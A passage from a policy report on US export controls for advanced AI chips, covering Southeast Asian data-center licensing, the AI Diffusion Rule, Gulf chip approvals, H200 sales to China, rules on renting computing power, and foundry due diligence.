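| American cloud company's subsidiary | Manama, Bahrain | Yes | Older country-group requirement, without the exclusion |
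| Chinese company's subsidiary | Frankfurt, Germany | Yes | The ultimate parent is in a D:5 country |
| German company | Frankfurt, Germany | No | Neither the destination nor the head office triggers a requirement |

If the German company opened a data center in Johor, it would need a license for the same chips it can buy freely in Frankfurt. An American competitor in Johor would not need one. Besides screening out Chinese buyers, the rule therefore favors American companies over those of allied countries.

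### How Southeast Asia has responded

Malaysia has the most to lose. Its data centers have drawn nearly US$100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on November 18 to comply with the US chip rules. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari was at the same time asking Washington to explain the license requirement and the treatment of services to third parties.

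Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit across 86 projects. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all sectors, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with around 38 billion each. The American exclusion could therefore shelter a good part of the industry, but these figures are for approved investments, not finished buildings, and the totals by country also include factories and other projects unrelated to data centers.

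A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers might struggle to get funding. A few days after the rule took effect, one anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data center project, based in Shanghai, thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. The manager added that operators sometimes reserve more electricity than they expect to use, to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might not have been built under the old rules either.

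On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not extend them to others. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes Anwar describing a condition that American companies could send chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. BIS's summary of the rule is about chips entering Malaysia and contains no such condition. Anwar may have been referring to wider trade talks, or conflating the two. He also insisted that companies from China and elsewhere must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips there for their own markets.

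The head-office test makes that position hard to apply to data centers. Malaysia can grant a Chinese operator land and connect it to the grid, but supplying the operator with American chips will still require an American license.

Singapore first responded by studying the rule, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has since called American claims that the country has excess capacity "misguided and wrong", according to The Straits Times. The dispute is over what it means when a country imports more chips than its known data centers can use. The surplus may have gone elsewhere, or the count of data centers may be incomplete.

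### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

With the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration tried to sort every country into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. Companies based in these countries could bring chips into any of them without applying for a license. The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS would normally refuse licenses. All other countries, including Singapore, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, were in the middle tier.

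A buyer in the middle tier could order chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year, about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, without a license. Larger orders needed a license and counted against the country's allocation, which was 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Companies that wanted more could seek validated end-user status.

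BIS often can't tell which of a hundred buyers will pass chips on to China. Case-by-case licensing depends on that judgment, but the allocation didn't, because it limited the loss to 50,000 chips even if every buyer in the country cheated. The drawback was that honest buyers had to compete for the same allocation.

The tiers also publicly ranked America's friends. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Germany could buy freely but Poland could not, even though goods normally move between them without border checks. The European Commission objected as soon as the rule came out. Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and argued that it would hurt American sales without improving security. Microsoft, which would have qualified for the most generous treatment, warned that countries in the middle tier would look to China for a more dependable supplier.

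This last objection depends on whether China had enough chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most of them in China. So a country that Washington offended had few alternatives in the short run. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because a government planning a decade of data centers will care who can supply it in 2030.

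The Trump administration agreed with the critics. When BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it objected that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". According to Morrison Foerster, industry and American partners and allies protested at the time. The rule had also included some limited steps toward restricting access to chips through the cloud, so suspending it left that gap open, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

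BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one. In November 2026 it formally removed the worldwide license requirement, most of the related license exceptions and the entry that controlled model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept both an exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment and its jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad, whatever their destination.

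The new rule has brought back part of what the administration objected to. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were in Biden's middle tier, and their companies again need licenses that German and Japanese companies don't need at home. They no longer face a fixed cap, which may let them buy more, but they have lost the 1,700-chip allowance and a published figure to plan around. Poland, Switzerland and India are much better off than under the tiers.

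### Approvals for G42 and Humain

While the old rule was suspended, the administration negotiated with individual governments about particular buyers. The two best known are in the Gulf. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the other company, Humain, in May 2025.

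G42 would have struggled to pass a test based on its past. American officials and members of Congress had worried for years about its links to Chinese companies, including Huawei. In early 2024 its investment arm said it had sold its stakes in China. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under an agreement in which G42 gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

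In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to invest in data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Reuters reported on a draft deal that would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies, even though an Emirati company had helped to win the deal.

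Approval for G42 itself to buy chips took longer. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor. The announcement did not spell these out, so outsiders don't know which customers each company may serve, how often inspectors will visit or what would cause it to lose the approval.

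The quantity is large by the standards of the abandoned tiers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, have a total processing performance of at least about 36,000 each:

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion

That is about 60% more for one company than the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for an entire middle-tier country, but well below the 5.1 billion that a national validated end user could eventually have received. The administration still limited exports, but it gave two companies more than the default for their countries, on terms it negotiated with them and their governments.

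### The American AI Exports Program

Negotiating with one buyer at a time is slow. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directing the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Through the program, the department asks groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign customers. A package includes chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a purpose such as health care or farming.

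Each group must name the countries or regions it wants to sell to, explain who will build and run the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. The Secretary of Commerce selects packages in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office. Selected packages can get federal support, such as loans, loan guarantees and diplomats' help in removing foreign trade barriers.

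This designation mainly concerns the seller. The government chooses a group of American suppliers and promotes their package, and the foreign buyer benefits indirectly. Selection does not replace a license, because the order requires every package to comply with American export controls. If a Thai hospital network buys a selected package from a Thai cloud company, the chips could still need BIS's permission. A refusal would be awkward, though, because other parts of the same government would already have endorsed the suppliers.

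### Which chips can go to China

China remains under the strictest country controls, but the administration has made an exception for chips one generation behind the best. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to "approved customers" in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. BIS wrote the policy into its regulations in January 2026.

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data to and from its main memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The performance limit restricts training a model, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the bandwidth limit restricts running one for users, which often depends more on how fast the chip can read from memory. The H200 has a performance of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, so it is below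 both limits. A Blackwell chip far exceeds the performance limit, so an application to send one to China still faces a presumption of denial.

The seller then has to show that the chip is already on sale in the United States, and that orders from China won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. Total shipments of a product to China, measured by processing performance, can't exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s to American data centers, it could send at most 300,000 to China.

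The buyer also can't use the chips for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and it must have procedures for screening its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm they are no more powerful than the seller claims.

The testing requirement also lets the government collect its share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States to reach the laboratory, so they can be taxed as imports. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The tariff applies to chips on their way to China, but exempts those that stay in the United States for uses such as American data centers.

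The policy's defenders argue that Chinese companies will keep depending on American chips and software if they can buy them legally, and that the money will pay for American research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* counters that the policy creates ambiguity and enforcement problems, and gives China more high-end chips than it could otherwise get, which helps it develop better frontier models. The 50% limit only partly addresses this, because the number of H200s China is allowed rises with the number American companies buy.

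Screening the buyer is also less useful in China than in Malaysia, where BIS wants to know whether chips sent to Johor will stay with a harmless customer. In China, BIS has to judge whether a large technology company will keep its commercial computing separate from work for the state, and American inspectors need the Chinese government's cooperation to check this.

### How Beijing decides who may buy

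An American license does not guarantee delivery, because the Chinese government also chooses among buyers. It wants its AI companies to have good chips, but also wants them to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers to help those chipmakers catch up. In 2025 it discouraged purchases of weaker Nvidia chips and, Reuters reported, told state-funded data centers to use Chinese ones.

China's treatment of the H200 changed within weeks. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents not to let the chips in, and that other officials had warned technology companies to buy them only when necessary. By the end of the month, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 in total. DeepSeek, a much smaller AI company, had approval subject to conditions that the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main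 economic planning agency, was still settling.

The public learned of these decisions from unnamed sources. Beijing did not publish a list of approved buyers like the one for validated end users, so outsiders have to guess its criteria from which companies it approved. The first approvals went to companies with huge computing needs and popular products, which fits a policy of allowing American chips where domestic ones would hold back an important company. A provincial data center that could use Huawei's chips instead was less likely to be approved.

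A Chinese company therefore needs two governments to approve the same purchase for nearly opposite reasons. It has to show Washington that the sale won't help China too much, and show Beijing that it can't manage without the chips. An AI company that convinces Beijing it urgently needs H200s to compete at the frontier may also give Washington a reason to deny the export license.

### Should American owners and negotiated deals get preference?

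The main argument for favoring American-owned operators is that the US can enforce its rules against them more easily. If chips disappear from an American company's site in Johor, BIS can demand records from the parent, fine it and refer its executives for prosecution without help from Malaysia. A large cloud company also has more to lose than a local reseller, since it needs new chips every year and often has government contracts. Each sale that BIS exempts from licensing also gives its licensing officers more time to review buyers they know less about.

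But a site isn't necessarily secure because its owner has its head office in the United States. The site's guards and technicians may work for the same local contractors as everyone else's, and its tenants may be as hard to identify. The location of a head office is also a poor measure of whether a foreign company can be trusted. A Japanese telephone company with a clean record going back decades needs a license in Malaysia, while a newly founded American company can qualify for the exclusion. BIS could have reduced this problem by exempting companies based in close allies, as the Diffusion Rule did for some purposes, but it would then have relied on allied governments to enforce the rules.

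BIS can't easily separate the security effect from a commercial one. A Malaysian bank that wants AI computing next month may choose an American provider because that provider already has chips. Malaysian officials could reasonably suspect that this commercial advantage was part of the purpose. If they do, they may be less willing to help investigate smuggling, and BIS needs their help with every operator that isn't American.

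Negotiated approvals can deal with some of these problems. A license for one buyer can set conditions that would make no sense in a general rule, such as removing a particular supplier's equipment. The US government can ask for these conditions before the chips ship, when it has the most influence. G42's break with its Chinese investments suggests that this approach works, at least for ownership and suppliers, which outsiders can partly check.

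These negotiations are rarely about security alone. The Emirates offered investment in American data centers along with promises to prevent diversion, and an official who wants the investment has a reason to accept weaker promises. The conditions on G42 and Humain are not public, so no one outside the talks can tell whether that happened. A company in Kuwait or Kazakhstan also can't learn from them how to get the same treatment, and it may conclude that its government's wealth matters more than its own security plan.

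## Who may rent or be granted computing power to train a model?

A company can train a model on chips it rents from a data center. It uploads its data and code, runs the training remotely and downloads the finished weights. Until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could usually rent one in another country. BIS has now restricted the largest of these rentals.

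### Why controls on shipping missed rentals

Most export controls apply when an item crosses a border, or changes hands or use in a foreign country. A chip that a data center rents out does neither, because it stays in the operator's rack and the tenant receives only the results of its calculations, even if the result is an entire AI model.

BIS took this view in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS treated software similarly. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without exporting anything, as long as they couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

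Under the head-office test of 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a license to install one advanced chip in Frankfurt, but it could rent 10,000 of them from a German company in the same city. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan objected in a January 2026 debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

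BIS did have one older power over rentals, its "catch-all" controls, which can require a license for otherwise unrestricted business that would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS warned in 2025 that these controls could apply to anyone who provided access to advanced chips for training AI models. But a cloud provider rarely knows how a customer's model will be used, so the warning probably stopped few rentals.

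### What section 744.24 requires

Section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added on November 19, 2026, still regulates chips rather than access to computing power. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The license is the responsibility of whoever ships the chips or, later, of the data center, so the tenant does not apply for one.

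Mainbach, an invented German company with a data center in Frankfurt, could previously buy advanced chips without a license. If it now rents a large number of chips to a games company whose parent is in Shenzhen, and its supplier knows this, the supplier needs a license for the next delivery. In the rule's preamble, BIS describes the requirement as covering chips destined for a data center that provides such access. Read literally, that includes chips Mainbach is buying for a hospital, if they are going into the same data center. A large Chinese tenant could therefore delay deliveries meant for the data center's other customers.

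The control applies at every foreign destination. The exclusion for groups headquartered in the United States applies only to the separate license requirement for five countries, so an American cloud company also needs a license to serve large Chinese customers from a site in Malaysia.

BIS will review applications to rent computing power case by case. That is more lenient than its policy on buying chips, since an application to send a top chip to China itself still faces a presumption of denial.

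The control applies to operators even if their equipment contains foreign parts. Morrison Foerster explains that the EAR's usual allowance for foreign-made products with little American content does not apply here, so a covered American chip remains covered after a German manufacturer builds it into a server.

The control doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. Section 744.24 would not stop the games company from giving up its chips in Frankfurt and renting the same number in Virginia, but the older controls on military and weapons uses would still apply.

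### How many chips is "significant"?

BIS drew the line at an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. To convert this into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A tenant can therefore use up to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. Nvidia often advertises twice the speed that BIS counts for the H100, because Nvidia assumes that half of a model's numbers are zero and can be skipped.

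The number is much smaller for newer chips. When a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The GB300, which G42 and Humain received permission to buy, has its highest TPP at 4 bits.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,920 | 574 |
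| Nvidia GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so a tenant with two full racks is below the threshold and a tenant with three is above it.

Splitting a rental between buildings doesn't necessarily help. BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose Mainbach rents the games company 500 H100s in Frankfurt and another 300 in Warsaw:

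500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000

300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600

Each amount is well below the threshold, but together they come to 12,665,600. Mainbach's supplier needs a license if the two sites are linked, but not if they run independently. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

BIS is less clear about how to count several tenants. In one passage it refers to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and in another to "companies" there. If Mainbach has three unrelated Chinese tenants with 300 H100s each, it seems to be below the threshold under the first wording but may be above it under the second. A cautious operator would add the tenants' chips together, at least until BIS responds to comments.

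The threshold also doesn't depend on how long a tenant uses the chips. TPP measures how fast chips can work, so a tenant would exceed the threshold by using 800 H100s for one weekend but not by using 750 for three years. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A tenant with 757 H100s gets 18,168 chip-hours a day, so it could match that in about five months without anyone needing a license under section 744.24.

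V3 is now an old model, and DeepSeek's figure left out the experiments that came before the final run. A company at the frontier needs far more computing power and can't wait five months for each attempt. The threshold makes it harder for Chinese companies to compete at the frontier, but it still leaves them ample computing power to train smaller models or adapt existing ones. They could also rent from several operators at once, and each operator may not know about the others.

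### Changes of use and the recommender exception

BIS anticipated that a data center might sign up harmless customers, receive its chips and then replace the customers. If Mainbach buys 2,000 H100s for a carmaker and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to the games company, it needs a license first, because the new use counts as a transfer even though the chips haven't moved. The requirement also applies to a company that bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

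BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop shows each visitor or the next video on a social media site. BIS decided that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exception is valuable to large Chinese internet companies, which need many chips to rank products and videos for hundreds of millions of users.

It may also be the hardest part of the rule to enforce, because the chips that run a recommender system can train a language model. Some newer recommender systems also use the same basic design as language models. Mainbach can see how much electricity its tenant's servers use and how much data they exchange, but it usually can't read the tenant's code. It can put a restriction in the contract and look for suspicious patterns, but it may not easily catch a tenant that runs recommendations by day and trains a chatbot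 at night.

### The deadline for existing services

Some data centers were already providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

An operator has to obtain the license in that time, not just apply for it. BIS ordinarily has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and that period can be paused while BIS waits for information. An operator that applies in mid-December could therefore miss the deadline even if BIS works at its normal pace.

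BIS didn't specify the restrictions in its summary of the deadline. The obvious one would be to stop the operator from receiving more chips, which would be serious for a company that is still building. An operator with a full data center and no plans to expand might keep its Chinese customers and risk the restrictions.

### Finding out who the tenant is

Overseas data centers that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba now have to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In practice, Mainbach has to find out where each large tenant is headquartered, who its ultimate parent is, and whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls part of it, directly or through other companies. The control also covers indirect access, so if a tenant resells computing time, Mainbach has to ask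 about the tenant's customers too.

Wise, a partner at the law firm Crowell, advises sellers of advanced chips to trace the ultimate beneficial ownership of customers everywhere, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them. This can take an afternoon for a publicly listed company, but it can take longer for a private one. A private company in Singapore, for example, may belong to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a fund whose investors are confidential.

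Public records often don't show who owns a customer. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that had opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public, because it interfered too much with privacy. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), which discusses BIS's suspended rule on affiliates of listed companies, warns that no commercial screening tool can add up the stakes that companies on different American lists hold in one customer. It adds that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may make it illegal to obtain some ownership data. A data center that asks a Chinese tenant about its shareholders could face the same legal problem.

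The threshold makes the job more manageable because few customers rent this much. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year. A provider can afford to investigate a customer who spends that much, and can refuse one who won't answer its questions. The provider is more likely to be fooled by a group that splits its order among five new companies with different directors, each renting too little to attract attention.

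A wrong answer doesn't automatically put Mainbach in breach, since the license requirement depends on its knowledge. But if the five new companies all pay from the same bank account, Mainbach would struggle to claim ignorance.

### The 2024 proposal for identity checks

In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses customers logged in from. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to do the same, and providers would have certified their compliance to the Commerce Department each year.

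The proposal would also have required providers to tell the department when a foreign customer's business with them could result in a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity. BIS wanted these reports to alert it to training runs, not to serve as requests for permission.

The two parts of the proposal came from different executive orders. President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, mainly to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. The AI reports came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS could still cite the 2021 order as a basis for identity checks, but the reporting duty has lost its original basis.

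BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The news agency IANS reports in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) that two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, which would be less necessary if they already had to report large training runs.

The proposal would have complemented section 744.24 by covering American data centers, where the new control doesn't apply. It wouldn't have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, but the provider would have had to establish who the company was. The proposal bound only American providers and their resellers, so a customer could have avoided the identity check by renting the same kind of chips from a foreign provider.

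### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS clear authority to regulate remote access as it regulates exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could apply these controls to chips in Virginia, because no export has to take place.

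The bill is broader than some of its supporters suggested. The definition printed in the Congressional Record refers to any "foreign person" and lists no countries, whereas Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, though it doesn't relax what prosecutors must prove about a defendant's state of mind in criminal cases. Baker McKenzie thinks many ordinary cloud services may fall outside the law because it requires a determination by the Secretary.

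The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed of any planned rules and their likely effect on the economy, but it wouldn't need their approval.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee the next day, according to Plural Policy, a website that tracks legislation. In August another tracker, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed it in committee, and in mid-November ABC News reported only that it had passed the House. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

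BIS has since done part of what the bill was meant to do, so the bill may seem less urgent, but a law would still be useful to the agency. A later administration could withdraw section 744.24 as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, and a data center might argue that BIS had exceeded its existing powers by regulating a service.

### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

BIS also made assertions about the legal status of data centers that rented chips to Chinese companies before the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". A great deal of money depends on the data centers' legal status, because BIS can penalize companies for past violations as well as restrict their future purchases.

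The operators can cite BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. They can also cite the House debate on the Remote Access Security Act, in which the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler of New York, said that physical export controls did not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, speaking for the Democrats, said that American laws did not "explicitly cover" it. Lawmakers arguing for a bill have a reason to exaggerate the gap it would fill, and their remarks wouldn't bind a court. Still, BIS's written statements that the practice was outside the regulations make it awkward for the government to claim that it was illegal all along.

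The government has a better case where a rental closely resembled a purchase. BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of the head-office test. Suppose an operator bought 5,000 chips to fill a single Chinese company's order, put them in a building that no one else used and let the company run them. BIS could argue that the Chinese company was the real end user from the start. That argument is much weaker for a cloud provider with hundreds of customers, a few of them Chinese. In either case, an operator who knew that a tenant was working for military intelligence could have broken the catch-all controls.

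BIS's recent guidance on chip purchases hasn't settled the question. On May 31, 2026, BIS said that the head-office test had remained in force even while it was declining to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* reports that data centers which may have received chips without a required license could keep using them "until further notice". The guidance covered obtaining chips, not renting them out, and permission to keep using a chip doesn't excuse obtaining it without a required license. Megaspeed of Singapore, the best-known company in this business, is under investigation for the suspected diversion of chips to China, not for renting them out.

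### Who gets publicly funded computing?

Many university researchers and small companies can't afford to rent hundreds of chips, so governments give some of them computing time. The officials who allocate it mainly consider whether a project is worthwhile and whether the applicant belongs to the country's research system or economy.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with other agencies and companies that contribute computing time and models. The EU's AI Factories combine public supercomputers with advice and training, mostly for startups and small companies. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and European governments jointly buy supercomputers, had chosen 19 AI Factories by October 2025. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn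 in Cambridge. The table gives the usual terms, which vary from call to call.

| | NAIRR pilot | EU AI Factories | UK AIRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers and teachers at universities, nonprofits and public bodies, and some small companies with federal research grants | Startups, other companies, researchers and public bodies | Academics, small companies and public bodies |
| Required connection | A US-based institution | Establishment in the EU or an associated country | A UK-based organization |
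| Selection | Expert review of a short proposal | Quick checks for small requests, expert review for large ones | Quick checks for small requests, competitive calls for large ones |
| Reporting | Report on results | Report on results | Report on use and results |

None of the three uses citizenship as its general test. A Chinese doctoral student in Ohio can work on a professor's NAIRR project because the university is American. Running a program on the chips isn't normally a deemed export, as long as the student doesn't receive controlled technology. Eligibility depends on a connection with an institution, which knows the student, can discipline them and wants to keep its own access.

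For companies, these tests are looser than the American head-office test. A startup can be established in Paris and have a parent company elsewhere. To find out who ultimately benefits from a grant, European officials have to ask about ownership separately, and they face the same incomplete records as Mainbach.

The reports are also less useful for security than those BIS requires from an approved data center, which must list its customers twice a year. Research reports mostly arrive after the computing time has been used, and recipients write them to show that their projects succeeded. But NAIRR and EuroHPC publish the names of many projects they support, so outsiders can see who received computing time and for what, which they can't do for commercial rentals.

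These machines are large by the standards of section 744.24. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with about the same TPP as an H100. Their combined TPP is roughly 86 million, seven times the section's threshold. But its operators divide that computing power among many projects. Fast Lane, the AI Factories' middle category for companies, allowed up to 50,000 chip-hours when EuroHPC introduced it in 2025. A Chinese company renting 757 H100s, just under the American threshold, would use 50,000 chip-hours in less than three days.

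## Which chip designers can a foundry treat as trusted?

A company that can't buy or rent an advanced chip can try to design one and pay a foundry to make it. Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and they earn a sizable share of their revenue this way (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A cloud provider knows that it is renting out H100s, while a foundry has to rely on a design file and its customer's description of what the chip will do.

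The design file may not help the foundry much. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts can forbid foundries from analyzing the file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from its design anyway. The foundry also may not see the finished product. It makes dies, the small pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, and often sends them to another company for packaging, which means mounting one or more dies in a case with electrical connections and sometimes memory. A customer could order a modest die and then have a packaging company combine several into a chip that needs a license.

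### The TSMC dies in Huawei's chips

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 foundries that use American technology have needed a license to make chips for it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC notified the American government and, according to Reuters, stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei.

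The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, later reported that officials believed TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. If so, one customer's orders supplied Huawei with far more computing power than most smugglers could.

BIS wrote in the foundry rule it released three months later that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical", though it did not name the case. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced the rule and the addition of 16 organizations in China and Singapore, including Sophgo, to the Entity List.

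### The presumption

Before 2025, BIS gave foundries a red flag to look for: a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control limits. Foundries had only their customers' statements to guide them on those chips.

The foundry due diligence rule, which foundries had to follow from January 31, 2025, reversed the default by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip they export belongs under entry 3A090.a and is meant for a data center. The presumption applies to logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with transistors that are not flat. Most modern phone and laptop processors fall into this group.

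A chip really belongs under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also belongs there if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, the TPP divided by the area of its advanced dies in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Most phone processors are well below these limits, so the foundry needs a way to show that a chip is harmless. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) counts three:

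- An approved or authorized designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, for example in a datasheet, and they are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that it has few enough transistors.
- An approved packaging company packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

A foundry may accept an approved designer's statement that a chip is below the limits, but approval does not exempt the designer's chips from export controls. Nvidia is an approved designer, for example, and its H100 is still controlled under 3A090.a.

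### Counting transistors

The attestations use transistor counts because a foundry can count transistors more reliably than it can judge a chip's performance. The finished package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS left out 2028, so a literal reading would return the limit to 30 billion that year. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to apply in 2028 too.

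The simplest way to count is to multiply the area of each advanced die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter, then add up the dies in the package. Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimeter and a customer orders a die of 250 square millimeters:

250 × 90 million = 22.5 billion

One die is below the limit, but a package with two dies has 45 billion transistors and is above it, so whoever packages the chip has to provide the attestation.

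The method overestimates because no real design fills every part of a die as tightly as possible. For Nvidia's A100, an 826-square-millimeter AI chip from 2020, the formula gives about 74 billion transistors at the same density, but the chip has only 54 billion. In a close case, the foundry or packaging company can use design software to estimate the count more accurately from the customer's file.

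Transistor count is also only a rough guide to performance. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, far above the limit for an attestation, so a foundry making a chip like this needs a statement from a trusted designer. A small chip that uses nearly all its transistors for AI arithmetic could perform better than other chips with the same count, but BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip.

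### Approved and authorized designers

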